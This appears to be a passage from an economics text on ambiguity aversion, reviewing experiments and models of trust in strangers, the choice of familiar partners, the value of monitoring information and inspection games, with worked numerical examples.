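*Self-Confirming Equilibrium and Model Uncertainty* (Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, 2015) models an Italian proverb, which warns that whoever leaves the old road for a new one knows what he is losing but not what he will find. In the model, people play repeatedly against changing strangers, and each player eventually learns the average payoff of her usual strategy. In a self-confirming equilibrium, each player's beliefs fit everything she has observed, and her strategy is the best one given those beliefs. This is a looser condition than Nash equilibrium, because a player can be wrong about strategies she has never tried and nothing she observes will correct the mistake.

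Earlier versions of the concept assumed expected utility. Battigalli and colleagues replaced that assumption with the smooth rule and showed the effect in a game with three options. The safe option pays the player a fixed amount between 1 and 1.5, say 1.2. The other two are guessing games in which she and her opponent each choose heads or tails. The low-stakes game pays her 2 if the choices match and 1 otherwise, and the high-stakes game pays her 4 if they match and nothing otherwise.

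An expected-utility player always ends up in the high-stakes game. Whatever share of opponents she expects to choose heads, picking the more likely side gives her at least an even chance of a match, so her expected payoff is at least 2. People who play the low-stakes game regularly learn that opponents split evenly, so they know its expected payoff is 1.5.

Suppose an ambiguity-averse player has played the low-stakes game for years. She knows that it is worth 1.5, but she has never seen what opponents do when the stakes are high. She might think it equally likely that all of them choose heads or that all of them choose tails. If she averages square roots, as the mildly averse player did with the stranger, the high-stakes game is worth only 1 to her, and she keeps playing the low-stakes game. A player with the same aversion would not stay at the safe option, because the low-stakes game is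 worth about 1.46 to her even with the least favourable beliefs. But a maxmin player who has only ever taken the safe option may keep taking it, because she has seen nothing of her opponents and so values the low-stakes game at 1 and the high-stakes game at 0.

This example depends on Battigalli and colleagues not allowing players to randomise. If the player could toss a coin to choose between heads and tails, she would match half the time whatever her opponents did, and the high-stakes game would be worth 2 with no ambiguity. A coin doesn't help in an ordinary deal with a stranger, because the player can normally bet only that he will deliver.

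In general, the set of self-confirming equilibria grows as players become more averse to ambiguity. A player knows what payoffs to expect from her usual strategy, so its value to her doesn't depend on her attitude to ambiguity. But an untried strategy becomes less valuable to her as her aversion rises. If she had no reason to switch before, she still has none when she becomes more averse, as long as her beliefs stay the same. This result doesn't imply that averse players will get stuck, because every Nash equilibrium remains possible for them too.

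The same reasoning applies to a choice between suppliers. Suppose the old supplier delivers 45 per cent of the time and strangers actually deliver 70 per cent of the time. The maxmin player loses 25 per deal by staying with the old supplier, and she never learns this from her own experience. An expected-utility player makes the same mistake only if she estimates that strangers deliver less than 45 per cent of the time, while the maxmin player makes it even if her best estimate is 55 per cent.

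The result also requires that players observe their own payoffs. Otherwise years of dealing with the same partner do not reduce the ambiguity about him, as when a client cannot judge an adviser's advice even afterwards. The effect also disappears if what a player learns does not depend on what she does. For example, a buyer who can read every supplier's delivery record knows as much about strangers as about her own supplier, without having dealt with them. In that case every self-confirming equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium, whatever the players' attitude to ambiguity.

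Another reason the model fits long relationships less well is that its players care only about the current round, so they never try something new to learn from it. They also ignore how their choices affect other people's later behaviour, whereas the prospect of more orders is one of the main reasons for a supplier to treat a regular customer well. Pozzi (2025) extends the model to players who come to doubt their beliefs and consider more extreme possibilities that still fit the evidence. In the running example, widening the stranger's range to 0.2–0.9 would leave the midpoint at 0.55 but lower his value from 30 to 20 for a maxmin player.

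### Betrayal or bad luck

Researchers have used related experiments on trust to test whether people demand better odds from a stranger than from a chance device. Iris Bohnet and Richard Zeckhauser designed one such test in 2004. Bohnet, Greig and colleagues (2008), in *Betrayal Aversion*, extended it from the United States to Brazil, China, Oman, Switzerland and Turkey, with 833 participants in all.

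The first player can take 10 points for herself and 10 for an anonymous partner, or she can trust him to choose between an equal split of 15 points each and a split that gives him 22 and her 8. The researchers asked her how large the share of partners who choose the equal split would have to be for her to trust one of them. Meanwhile, the partners made their choices. If the actual share was at least as high as her threshold, her own partner's choice decided the payoffs. Otherwise, both got 10. An expected-utility player does best by stating her true threshold, because a higher one could exclude gambles she wants and a lower one could commit her to gambles she does not want.

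Other participants faced the same payoffs, but a draw from an urn decided between the two splits. A third group faced the draw with no second person involved. A player who cares only about her own average points should take the gamble if her chance of the higher payoff is above 2/7, or about 0.29.

| What decides the outcome | Average lowest acceptable chance of the good outcome |
|---|---|
| The partner | 0.55 |
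| A draw that also pays a second person | 0.40 |
| A draw that pays only the player | 0.45 |

People demanded a chance of the good outcome that was 15 percentage points higher from a partner than from a random draw with the same payoffs. Bohnet and colleagues call this betrayal aversion: a player who loses because someone exploited her trust suffers more than one who loses the same amount by bad luck. If the utility of the bad outcome is 0 and that of the good outcome is 1, the two averages imply that betrayal lowers the utility of the bad outcome by a third of a unit. The gap was largest in Oman (25 points) and the United States (22), and it was not statistically significant in Brazil or China. In all six countries the average threshold was higher than the share of partners who chose the equal split, which ranged from 28 to 46 per cent.

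Bohnet and colleagues meant their design to rule out ambiguity as an explanation. They argued that even an ambiguity-averse player would state the same threshold for a partner as for a draw, because she doesn't need to know the share of trustworthy partners to state the lowest share she would accept.

Li, Turmunkh and Wakker (2020), in *Social and strategic ambiguity versus betrayal aversion*, dispute this argument, which depends on a player considering each possible share separately, as if she already knew it. She states her threshold before she learns the share, so she may see a single gamble that could give her 15, 10 or 8 with unknown chances, and raise her threshold to make the sure 10 more likely.

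Their numerical example has a player who dislikes ambiguity but does not mind betrayal. If she used expected utility, her threshold would be 0.25 in both versions. With strong ambiguity aversion, it is 0.73 when a partner decides and 0.39 when a draw decides. But the example also assumes that she holds different beliefs in the two versions. She is half confident that only 29 per cent of partners are trustworthy, while she considers every composition of the urn equally likely. With the same beliefs in both versions, the two thresholds would be equal, so the example shows that ambiguity aversion can magnify pessimism about people but does not produce a gap by itself.

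### Separating beliefs from dislike of ambiguity

A person may refuse to trust a stranger because she expects him to cheat, or because she dislikes not knowing the odds. Li, Turmunkh and Wakker (2018), in *Trust as a decision under ambiguity*, separated these reasons by measuring matching probabilities. The maxmin player in the running example would value a bet that pays a prize if her partner delivers as much as a 30 per cent chance of the same prize, so 30 per cent is her matching probability for that bet. Her matching probability for a bet that he fails is 20 per cent. The two add up to 50 per cent. An expected-utility player's would add up to 100 per cent whatever she believed about him, so the shortfall measures aversion to ambiguity even if the player's beliefs are unknown.

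In the experiment, the partner had three choices. He could split the money equally (€15 each), keep €18 and leave her €10, or keep €22 and leave her €8. The safe option gave both €10. Each participant made 24 choices between lottery tickets and bets on her partner's decision, which gave matching probabilities for each of his three choices and for each pair of them. Two numbers summarise her attitude:

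aversion = 1 − (average for single choices + average for pairs)

insensitivity = 1 − 3 × (average for pairs − average for single choices)

An expected-utility player's averages are one third and two thirds, so her aversion and insensitivity are both zero. A player who treats every uncertain event as fifty-fifty has an average of one half for both. Her aversion is also zero, but her insensitivity is 1 because she does not distinguish likely events from unlikely ones when she bets.

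The 182 participants were students in Rotterdam. Li and colleagues dropped 20 for repeatedly valuing a single choice above a pair that contained it. In the sample, 54 per cent trusted their partner. Among the partners, 22 per cent split equally, 25 per cent took the middle option and 53 per cent took the selfish one. At those rates trusting paid about €10 on average, the same as the safe option, so a risk-neutral expected-utility player with correct beliefs would have been almost indifferent between the two.

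Among people with the same beliefs, those one standard deviation more averse to ambiguity were 8 percentage points less likely to trust. A similar increase in optimism about the partner went with a probability of trusting that was 26 points higher for someone with no insensitivity, but only 15 points higher for someone in the most insensitive quarter or so of the sample. The median participant was not averse to ambiguity, so aversion cannot explain distrust among students in general, though it helps explain why some trusted and others did not. These results are correlations, since the researchers measured people's attitudes and did not change them.

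In the 2020 paper, Li and colleagues used the same measure to compare bets on people with bets on chance. They randomly assigned 248 students to one of three sources of uncertainty. Some bet on a card from a deck with an unknown mix of letters. Others bet on which of three snacks a fellow student would choose for herself, which involved social ambiguity but no possibility of betrayal. The remaining 80, whose data were also included in the earlier paper, bet on a partner's choice in the trust game.

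| Source of the uncertainty | Participants | Average aversion | Average insensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card from an unknown deck | 88 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| A student's choice of snack | 80 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| A partner's choice in the trust game | 80 | −0.05 | 0.28 |

The students were less averse to uncertainty about people than to uncertainty about cards, whether or not betrayal was possible. Only their aversion to the card deck was significantly different from zero, and aversion did not differ significantly between the two human sources. Li and colleagues therefore attribute the difference between people and chance to social ambiguity instead of betrayal. But these students preferred betting on people, which is the opposite of what Bohnet and Zeckhauser found. The experiment casts doubt on betrayal aversion, but it doesn't explain why the earlier participants demanded better odds from a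 partner.

The two methods may also measure different things. A student in Rotterdam could bet that her partner would be selfish and win if he was. The aversion score averages over all his choices, so it might not reflect a special dislike of being cheated. However, Li and colleagues cite two other teams that found no betrayal aversion with different designs. A third study, by Simone Quercia in 2016, simplified the original procedure and found the gap again, which suggests that confusing instructions were not the only cause.

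The students were less sensitive to likelihood in the trust game than with snacks or cards. People with this insensitivity overvalue unlikely successes and undervalue likely ones. They would rather bet on a stranger than on chance when success is unlikely, but prefer to bet on chance when success is likely. Their preference for familiar partners should therefore be strongest when most strangers are reliable, which is when they lose the most by avoiding strangers.

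Chip Heath and Amos Tversky proposed in 1991 that people mind ambiguity less when they feel knowledgeable about its source. Students may feel that they understand other students, even ones they have never met, but they have no similar knowledge of a hidden deck of cards. Li and colleagues suggest that this explains their results, and point to people who prefer to bet on domestic shares over foreign ones, or on the weather at home over the weather abroad. If the explanation is right, the behavior of a stranger from one's own group is not very ambiguous, and a better test would compare familiar people with unfamiliar ones.

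### Local and foreign opponents

Kelsey and Le Roux compared how students play against local and foreign opponents, using 181 students at the University of Exeter and St Stephen's College in Delhi. One group of 60 played against students from their own college. Another 61 students, all in Exeter, played against Indian students who had made their choices earlier. The remaining 60, also in Exeter, played against both kinds of opponent and could choose differently for each. Everyone played two games of complements and two of substitutes, each with a safe action for players who had doubts about their opponent. Between games, they made choices about an Ellsberg-style urn.

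Row and column players had different payoffs. In the games of complements, only the row players' choices distinguish the theory of ambiguity from Nash equilibrium, so the table leaves out the column players for those games. The table's last two columns show the group that faced both kinds of opponent, and the row players' percentages in them follow from the test statistics that Kelsey and Le Roux report.

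| Share choosing the safe action | Local only | Foreign only | Both: against local | Both: against foreign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row players, complements, game 1 | 63% | 83% | 67% | 63% |
| Row players, complements, game 2 | 73% | 87% | 67% | 50% |
| Row players, substitutes, game 1 | 50% | 50% | 67% | 50% |
| Row players, substitutes, game 2 | 67% | 67% | 60% | 67% |
| Column players, substitutes, game 1 | 80% | 71% | 70% | 77% |
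| Column players, substitutes, game 2 | 77% | 65% | 50% | 60% |

Kelsey and Le Roux conclude that there is little evidence of a familiarity effect. In the first two rows of the table, row players were more cautious when they faced only foreigners, which suggests such an effect. But each group had only about 30 row players, so the 20-point difference in the first game comes from six people. Column players in the games of substitutes were less cautious with foreigners. Averaged over the six rows, the safe share was 68 per cent against local opponents and 70 per cent against foreign ones. Among students who faced both, it was 63 per cent against local opponents and 61 per cent against foreign ones. A regression on all the choices also showed no significant difference between the groups.

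Some students did describe the reasoning the theory predicts. They wrote that they took a safe payoff because they weren't sure of the reasons for the foreign player's decisions. There may have been too few of these students to affect the averages, or others may have been just as unsure about local opponents, since safe choices were common against both.

Even a clear difference would have been hard to interpret. The Indian students had already played, so the Exeter students knew their choices affected the payoffs of local opponents but not those of the Indian students. A student who cares about fairness could therefore have treated the two groups differently for reasons unrelated to ambiguity. In one game of substitutes, about 40 per cent of row players chose the action that leads to equal payoffs, which suggests fairness mattered to some of them.

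A partner's nationality can change what a player expects as well as how sure she is of it. Laban-Peryman and Kelsey (2021), in *Ambiguity when playing coordination games across cultures*, had British and East Asian students in Exeter play with people from their own culture or the other one. The British students acted as though East Asians would be more cautious than other British people, but the results did not support this stereotype. If taking a risk pays off only when both players do it, someone who expects caution should be cautious herself, even if she is an expected-utility player. Her caution is therefore not clear evidence of ambiguity aversion, and the experiment with the grandmother and the game theorist had the same weakness.

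The urn choices are another reason not to infer how people treat partners from how they bet on balls. When all winning balls paid the same, 73 per cent of students bet on the kind whose number they knew. When the prize for that kind fell by just 5 per cent, 74 per cent bet on one of the unknown kinds. Students who played safe in the games were, if anything, slightly less likely to bet on the known balls, so a firm could not use urn bets to find out which of its buyers would avoid new suppliers.

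### When people choose their partners

In all these experiments the researchers assigned the partners, but preferring a familiar partner usually means choosing that person over someone else. Sociologists have studied such choices more directly than economists who work on ambiguity have.

Peter Kollock's *The Emergence of Exchange Structures* (1994) starts from a contrast between two markets in Thailand. Rice buyers can judge quality on the spot and often deal with whoever has the best price. The quality of raw rubber becomes clear only after processing, and rubber buyers tend to stay with the same growers for years. Kollock reproduced this difference in a laboratory market. In one version, buyers knew the quality of the goods before they paid. In the other, sellers could misstate it and buyers found out only afterwards. When quality was uncertain, buyers and sellers formed more lasting pairs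 and trusted their regular partners more, and some passed up better offers from people they had not tried.

Both ambiguity aversion and expected utility predict this. Suppose half of all strangers are careful and deliver with probability 0.8, while the other half are careless and deliver with probability 0.3. An expected-utility player puts a new stranger's chance of delivery at 0.55. If he delivers once, he is probably careful, and her estimate rises to 0.66. After two deliveries it is 0.74. If he fails the first time, it drops to 0.41 and she tries someone else. She soon settles on a partner who has treated her well, even though she has no dislike of unknown probabilities. When she can see quality in advance, she learns nothing useful from a partner's record, so she has no reason to be loyal. Passing up a better offer can also be sensible if the new seller might be lying about it.

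A seller who expects repeat orders loses more by cheating, so a regular partner may be more honest than the same person would be in a single deal. People may also grow to like their partners, or find it tiresome to search for new ones. It would be evidence of ambiguity aversion in particular if a buyer stayed with a partner whose record she knew was worse than her best estimate for a stranger, as in the example with 0.45 and 0.55. Kollock's experiment was not designed to isolate that case.

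Firms show a similar pattern in their alliances. In *Does Familiarity Breed Trust?* (1995), Ranjay Gulati studied alliances that companies announced between 1970 and 1989. Some involved shared ownership, such as a joint venture, which gives each side formal control and lets it see what the other is doing. Others relied on a contract alone. Firms that had worked together before were less likely to use shared ownership, and Gulati argued that experience had given them enough trust to do without it.

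A narrower range of probabilities could produce this result. A maxmin firm that learns more about its partner fears the worst case less, even if its best estimate of the partner's reliability stays the same, so it needs less control. But an expected-utility firm would also relax its control if its estimate had risen, and estimates probably do rise among firms that ally again, because those that had a bad experience tend not to come back. Partners may also have learned to work together, or fear losing future projects if they misbehave. Alliance records show which form the firms chose but not what they believed about each other, so they cannot show whether familiarity made firms more optimistic or only more certain.

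## What it is worth to learn what a partner will do

A player who dislikes ambiguity could pay to learn more about strangers instead of keeping to familiar partners. Whether she pays more than an expected-utility player depends on what she would learn. For simplicity, suppose that monitoring does not change the partner's behavior, because he does not know about it or does not care.

### Learning whether he will deliver

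Suppose a monitor in the running example reveals, before the player commits, whether the partner will deliver this time. She makes the deal and gets 100 if he will, and stays out and gets 40 if he won't. If the chance of delivery is *p*, her expected payoff is 100*p* + 40(1 − *p*), or 40 + 60*p*.

The maxmin player calculates her payoff with the monitor at the worst probability, 0.3, and gets 58. Without the monitor she would stay out and have 40, so she would pay up to 18 for it. The expected-utility player uses a probability of 0.55 and gets 73. Without the monitor she would make the deal, which she values at 55, so she would also pay up to 18.

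The two prices are equal only because of the numbers chosen here. If the range widens around the same midpoint of 0.55, the expected-utility player's price stays at 18 but the maxmin player's price changes.

| Range for the chance of delivery | Maxmin value without the monitor | Maxmin value with the monitor | Most she would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0.55 | 55 | 73 | 18 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 50 | 70 | 20 |
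| 0.4 to 0.7 | 40 | 64 | 24 |
| 0.3 to 0.8 | 40 | 58 | 18 |
| 0.1 to 1.0 | 40 | 46 | 6 |

The amount she would pay for monitoring first rises with ambiguity and then falls. When the range is narrow, she would make the deal even without a monitor, so monitoring saves her 40 whenever the partner is going to fail. More ambiguity makes her fear failure more, and she pays more for this protection. Once the range is wide enough that she would otherwise stay out, monitoring instead earns her 60 whenever the partner is going to deliver. She then pays less as ambiguity grows, because she counts on delivery less. The price peaks where the worst probability of delivery is 0.4, at which she is indifferent between dealing and staying out. If she thought it possible that strangers never deliver, she would pay nothing.

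A high or low price for the monitor is therefore poor evidence of ambiguity aversion. In every row, an expected-utility player whose single estimate equals the bottom of the range would pay the same as the maxmin player. Offering the bet against delivery, which pays the player 40 now and costs her 100 if the partner delivers, again distinguishes the two players. An expected-utility player with an estimate of 0.3 pays 18 for the monitor whichever side of the deal she is offered, and with any other estimate she would also pay the same on both sides. The maxmin player with the range 0.3 to 0.8 pays 18 when she is offered the deal, but only 8 when she is offered the bet against it. Her worst case is now a 0.8 probability that the partner delivers, and she would then expect to take the bet and win 40 only one time in five.

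### Learning only how reliable he is

Most checks on a partner, such as references or a credit rating, reveal at best how reliable he is. A monitor that reveals the stranger's true probability of delivering, but not what he will do this time, removes all the ambiguity and leaves only risk, so it might seem ideal for an ambiguity-averse player.

The monitor is worth nothing to the maxmin player before she knows what it will reveal. The worst thing she could learn is that the partner's probability is 0.3, in which case she would stay out and get 40, as she would have done without the monitor. If she learned that it was 0.8, she would value the deal at 80, but she ignores this possibility because she evaluates the purchase by its worst case. She dislikes a wide range, yet she will not pay to narrow it when it could narrow towards the bad end. An arrangement that fixed the partner's probability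 at 0.55 would be worth 15 to her, but it would change the odds instead of revealing them.

An expected-utility player who considers every probability between 0.3 and 0.8 equally likely would pay 1 to learn the probability. One time in five, it turns out to be below 0.4. She then takes the sure 40 instead of a deal worth 35 on average, gaining 5.

The smooth rule gives a different answer. Snow (2010), in *Ambiguity and the value of information*, used this kind of model to study how greater ambiguity and greater aversion to it affect the value of information. The table below applies the smooth rule to the running example, with equal weight on 0.3 and 0.8 as before. The expected-utility player would pay 5 to learn the probability here, instead of 1, because the bad news is worse and more likely.

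| How the player decides | Price for learning whether he will deliver | Price for learning his probability |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 18 | 5 |
| Smooth rule, mild aversion | 20 | 6 |
| Smooth rule, strong aversion | 24 | 7 |
| Maxmin | 18 | 0 |

A moderately averse player therefore pays more than a neutral one for either kind of information. As her aversion grows further, both prices eventually fall towards the maxmin player's, for the same reason as before. They begin to fall once she is so averse that she would stay out without the monitor.

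Even a maxmin player will pay to learn probabilities if every possible answer lets her do better than she would without it. Suppose she can deal with one of two strangers. She knows that one delivers with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.3, but not which is which. Dealing with either is worth 30 to her, so she stays out. If a monitor identifies the better one, whichever he is, she deals with him and values the deal at 80. She will pay up to 40 for this, while an expected-utility player who thinks each stranger is equally likely to be the better one will pay up to 25. If the maxmin player thinks of tossing a coin to choose between them, she can secure a 0.55 probability of delivery without a monitor, and she too will pay only up to 25.

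### When information makes things worse

An expected-utility player never pays to avoid information, since she can ignore it. Eichberger and Pasichnichenko (2025), in *Value of Partial Information*, trace the standard theory to David Blackwell, who showed in 1951 that one source of information is more valuable than another in every decision problem exactly when it is more informative in a statistical sense. His theorem assumes that people maximise expected utility and know how the signals relate to the facts, and without those assumptions information can leave them worse off.

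Suppose a haulage firm has delivered 55 per cent of its orders for so long that the player treats this probability as known. A day crew and a night crew each handle half of the orders, and she has no idea how the failures divide between them. The day crew might always deliver and the night crew only 10 per cent of the time, or the other way round. Before she places an order, she values it at 55 and prefers it to the sure 40. If somebody then tells her which crew would handle it, the probability of delivery could be anywhere between 0.1 and 1.0, whichever crew it is, so she values the order at 10 and stays out.

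Statisticians use the term dilation for this situation, in which every possible signal widens the range of probabilities for the event that matters. Li (2020), in *Preferences for partial information and ambiguity*, describes it as well known and cites a 1993 paper by Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman. In the example, the player can foresee she will end up with 40 instead of 55 whichever crew she hears about, so she would pay up to 15 not to be told. An expected-utility player who has no reason to think one crew better than the other still puts the probability at 0.55 and places the order.

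It is impossible for both crews to have delivery rates of only 10 per cent. Before the player knows which crew she will get, the crews' unknown records offset each other exactly, and the plan "place the order whichever crew it is" is worth 55. Once she knows the crew, she loses this protection and abandons the plan. This change in preference is called dynamic inconsistency, and it occurs even though nothing she could have learned would surprise her.

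Siniscalchi (2011), in *Dynamic choice under ambiguity*, connects such reversals to violations of the sure-thing principle, like those in Ellsberg's urn. He analyses a player who deals with reversals by "consistent planning", an idea from the 1950s. She predicts what she will do at each later point and chooses only among plans she will carry out. The haulage firm's customer would not carry out a plan to learn which crew it is and order anyway, so she can get the 55 only by not finding out. If she could place a binding order first, learning the crew afterwards would not change what she gets.

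Refusing information therefore results from ambiguity aversion combined with a particular way of revising plans. Galanis (2021) explains that expected utility is compatible with both dynamic consistency and consequentialism, but ambiguity-sensitive preferences must in general relax one of them. Dynamic consistency requires that a plan that was best at the start remains best later. Consequentialism requires that a person's later preferences ignore past actions and events that did not happen. The customer in the example gave up dynamic consistency. If she gives up consequentialism instead, she can place the order whichever crew she hears about, because it was worth 55 when she planned it, and the information does not make her worse off.

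Li shows that information can hurt even a dynamically consistent player who has no further decision to make. In Li's model, the player values a bet by working backwards through the news she expects to receive. In Ellsberg's urn, a bet on black or yellow has a known two-thirds chance of winning. Suppose she will first hear whether the ball is yellow, and only later its exact colour. If it is yellow, she has won. If it is not, it is red or black, and she then values the bet at 0 because there may be no black balls. Before hearing anything, she also considers that there may be no yellow balls, in which case she would be certain to hear "not yellow", so she values the bet at 0 instead of two thirds of the prize.

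This player makes two worst-case assumptions that contradict each other. If there are no yellow balls, all 60 uncertain balls are black, and the bet still wins two times in three. A critic could reasonably call this a fault of the backward method rather than a reason to avoid news. The method works because Li's axioms include separability between possible news items, which Li describes as the most substantial assumption in the model.

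Within this model, Li proves that a player dislikes partial information exactly when she has a property called event complementarity. Suppose that, given some event, she would accept a sure amount in place of what an option pays if that event happens. Event complementarity means that replacing the option's payoff in that event with this sure amount never makes the whole option more attractive to her beforehand. She prefers to judge uncertain parts together when their uncertainties may cancel out. Players who follow the maxmin rule always have the property, at least in the weak sense that partial information never makes them better off in this model. Players who follow the smooth rule may lack it, but they still never prefer partial information about a bet whose odds they know. Players with multiplier preferences, a family of ambiguity-averse preferences that respects the sure-thing principle,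 are indifferent to partial information.

An averse player is therefore most likely to refuse details about an old partner, whose overall record she already knows well.

### Which monitors to buy

Information that reveals for certain whether the partner will deliver is safe for an ambiguity-averse player, since it leaves no range of probabilities. Less conclusive information may still be useful, depending on its accuracy. Suppose a monitor predicts whether the partner will deliver and is right 80 per cent of the time, both when the partner delivers and when the partner fails. In the original example, a maxmin player who follows its predictions expects at least 49 and would pay up to 9 for them, slightly more than the 8 an expected-utility player would pay. If the maxmin player knows only that the monitor is right between 60 and 100 per cent of the time, following it is worth slightly less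 in the worst case than the 40 she can guarantee without it, so she ignores it and pays nothing. The expected-utility player uses the midpoint, 80 per cent, and would still pay 8.

| What the player would learn | Maxmin player | Expected-utility player |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the stranger will deliver | pays 18 | pays 18 |
| The same, from a monitor that is right 80% of the time | pays 9 | pays 8 |
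| The same, from a monitor that is right 60–100% of the time | pays 0 | pays 8 |
| The stranger's probability of delivering | pays 0 | pays 1 |
| Which of two strangers is the reliable one | pays 40 | pays 25 |
| Which crew of a firm with a known record has her order | pays 15 to avoid it | pays 0 |

Eichberger and Pasichnichenko reach similar conclusions with a less extreme player, who averages over possibilities when she knows nothing about their likelihood, instead of assuming the worst. In their example, she sees one ball drawn from one of two equally likely urns and must guess which urn it came from. One urn contains six green balls, three blue and one of unknown colour, and the other has two green, five blue and three unknown. Even if she is quite averse to ambiguity, seeing the ball is worth about a tenth of the prize to her. But a player who is averse enough may refuse to look when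 there are ten more balls and she knows neither their colours nor which urn holds them.

Their model also distinguishes dislike of not knowing which signal will arrive from dislike of the ambiguity that remains once it has arrived. They prove a version of Blackwell's theorem for players who are neutral about the first, whatever their attitude to the second. So a player who is averse to ambiguity about her partner can still prefer the more informative of two monitors in every decision, if "more informative" takes account of how much each signal leaves unknown.

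### Giving up money to know less

When people avoid information in ordinary life, there are usually several possible reasons. Li cites a study in which 40 per cent of adults from families with hereditary breast and ovarian cancer declined the results of a genetic test. They may have disliked ambiguity or been afraid of bad news. To separate such motives, Kops and Pasichnichenko (2020), in *A Test of Information Aversion*, ran an urn experiment with 115 participants in Heidelberg.

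Each of two urns held 21 balls. Five were green and numbered 1, five were blue and numbered 2, and the other eleven were an unknown mix of green balls numbered 3 and blue balls numbered 4. Participants could bet on the numbers 1 and 2, with 10 chances in 21, or on 3 and 4, with 11. A winning bet paid €10 and a losing one €4. For the second urn, the experimenters drew the ball and announced its colour before participants bet, and all the payoffs were 50 cents higher. Finally, participants chose between their bet on the first urn and their bet on the second.

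Learning the ball's colour widens the range of possible odds, as learning the crew's name did. If the ball is green, the chance that it carries a 3 is anywhere between 0 and 11 in 16. The same range applies to a 4 if the ball is blue. An expected-utility player who expects the eleven balls to split evenly still gives the better bet an 11 in 21 chance and accepts the second urn with its 50-cent bonus. A maxmin player who thinks that between four and seven of the eleven are green needs a bonus of 48 cents, so she also accepts, but only just. A maxmin player who considers every split possible needs about €1.27 and refuses.

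In the experiment, 62 per cent of participants gave up the 50 cents and chose the urn without the information. Among those who were ambiguity averse in separate choices, the share was 77 per cent. Ambiguity-averse participants made up 42 per cent of those who gave up the money and 21 per cent of those who did not, a statistically significant difference. Participants who gave up the money also reported a larger drop in confidence between the first urn and the second.

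However, only about a third of participants were ambiguity averse by this measure. The published percentages imply that 41 of the other 76 also gave up the money, so most of the people who gave it up were not classified as averse. Either the two questions that measured aversion missed many averse people, or something else also makes such information unattractive. The result on dynamic inconsistency is weaker still. Averse participants were more likely than others to switch between the two kinds of bet when they knew the colour (51 against 28 per cent), but participants who switched were not significantly more likely to give up the money.

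Participants had also already heard the colour when they made the final choice. They turned down a bet that the information had made ambiguous, but they could not refuse to hear the information. Kops and Pasichnichenko treat turning down the bet as equivalent to refusing the information because the bets are symmetric between green and blue, which is reasonable if people foresee how the announcement will affect them. In the published version, *Testing Negative Value of Information and Ambiguity Aversion* (2023), Pasichnichenko and Kops again found that information had a negative value when it made hedging against ambiguity impossible, and that this correlated with ambiguity aversion. They could not reproduce the result with complexity alone or with information of uncertain reliability, which makes confusion a less likely explanation.

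### Paying by the second to learn more

In a University of York experiment, reported in an early draft of *Learning under Ambiguity when Information Acquisition is Costly* (Georgalos and Hey, 2019), 114 participants bet £10 on the colour of a token from one of two bags. The known bag was half red and half blue. The other was biased, and participants knew by how much but not towards which colour. Before betting, they could pay by the second to watch a noisy signal for up to a minute. The signal drifted in the direction of the bias, and the information was useful whichever colour it favoured. Each person played 20 rounds.

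The design tests a theory by Larry Epstein and Shaolin Ji. Their player follows the maxmin rule and considers a range of probabilities that the bag favours red. As the range widens, she watches longer, because she needs more evidence to overcome the least favourable starting point. Beyond a certain width, the evidence she would need costs more than it is worth to her, so she bets on the known bag at once. Her demand for information rises with ambiguity and then drops to zero, much as in the running example. The theory also implies that nobody should pay for the signal and then bet on the known bag.

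| Cost per second | Larger colour in the biased bag | Rounds in which people bought information | Average viewing time | Known bag chosen when they bought none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2p | 65% | 64% | 9.7 seconds | 52% |
| 4p | 65% | 67% | 14.9 seconds | 77% |
| 2p | 80% | 53% | 17.8 seconds | 78% |
| 4p | 80% | 71% | 14.5 seconds | 89% |

Participants bought information in 64 per cent of all rounds. Georgalos and Hey argue that expected-utility players would have bought it almost every time. They classify 14 people (12 per cent) as extremely averse because they rarely bought information and then mostly chose the known bag. Choosing the known bag suggests aversion because an expected-utility player who has not watched the signal should be indifferent between the bags. When people bought information and then bet on the biased bag, they picked the right colour 72 per cent of the time.

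Other results fit the theory less well. After paying for the signal, people still bet on the known bag 14 per cent of the time. With the smaller bias, they watched for longer at the higher price, though the theory predicts that they would stop sooner. With either bias, they also bought information in a larger share of rounds at the higher price. Different people faced each price, so some of this may be chance, but it suggests that many did not weigh the cost of each second of watching against its benefit in the way the model assumes.

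Georgalos and Hey then estimated which model better described when each person stopped. They assigned 47 per cent of people to expected utility and 53 per cent to the ambiguity model, with an estimated range of about 0.35 to 0.65 for the chance that the bag favoured red. Since they compared only these two models, someone who watched longer because she overestimated the signal's noise would look ambiguity averse, even if she acted on a single estimate throughout.

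## Inspecting a party that reacts to inspection

Monitoring that a partner doesn't know about can only provide information about the partner's behavior. Auditors, tax offices and traffic police also want to deter violations, because people who expect an inspection may behave differently. The inspector then has to guess how many people will break the rules, and those people have to guess how often she inspects, so each side can face ambiguity about the other.

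### The inspector's decision

Suppose an inspection costs 10 and always finds a violation in time to prevent the damage. An undetected violation costs the inspector 100. She knows only that the chance of a violation is between 0.02 and 0.15. If she inspects, she pays 10 for certain. If she doesn't, she loses between 2 and 15 on average. The maxmin inspector plans for the worst case, an expected loss of 15, so she inspects. The expected-utility inspector uses the midpoint, 0.085, and expects to lose 8.5, so she doesn't inspect.

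Ambiguity aversion leads to more inspection here because inspecting replaces an unknown loss with a known one, as insurance does. It can lead to less inspection when the payoff from inspecting is uncertain and the payoff from not inspecting is known. Suppose a tax office pays 10 for an audit, recovers 100 if the taxpayer has cheated, and gets nothing if it leaves the return alone. If the chance of cheating is between 0.04 and 0.20, an expected-utility office that uses the midpoint, 0.12, expects to gain 2 from an audit. A maxmin office uses the worst case, 0.04, expects to lose 6, and leaves the return alone.

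*A Behavioral Accounting Study of Strategic Interaction in a Tax Compliance Game* (Kim and Waller, 2005) describes an earlier experiment from *An experimental investigation of auditor-auditee interaction under ambiguity* (Zimbelman and Waller, 1999). Auditees had an incentive to overstate the value of their assets, and auditors could take samples at a cost. Auditors took more samples to compensate for uncertainty about how the assets got their value. Ambiguity-averse auditors might well do this, but so might expected-utility auditors, since they learn more from a sample when they know less about the true value beforehand.

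### How the two sides affect each other

Now suppose that cheating gains the other party 10 but costs him 50 if the inspector comes, so he profits on average only when the chance of inspection is below 20 per cent. He would always cheat if she never came, but if she always came he would never cheat and her inspections would be a waste of money. In the Nash equilibrium, she inspects 20 per cent of the time, which makes him indifferent between cheating and complying. He cheats 10 per cent of the time, so she is indifferent between paying 10 to inspect and risking a loss of 100.

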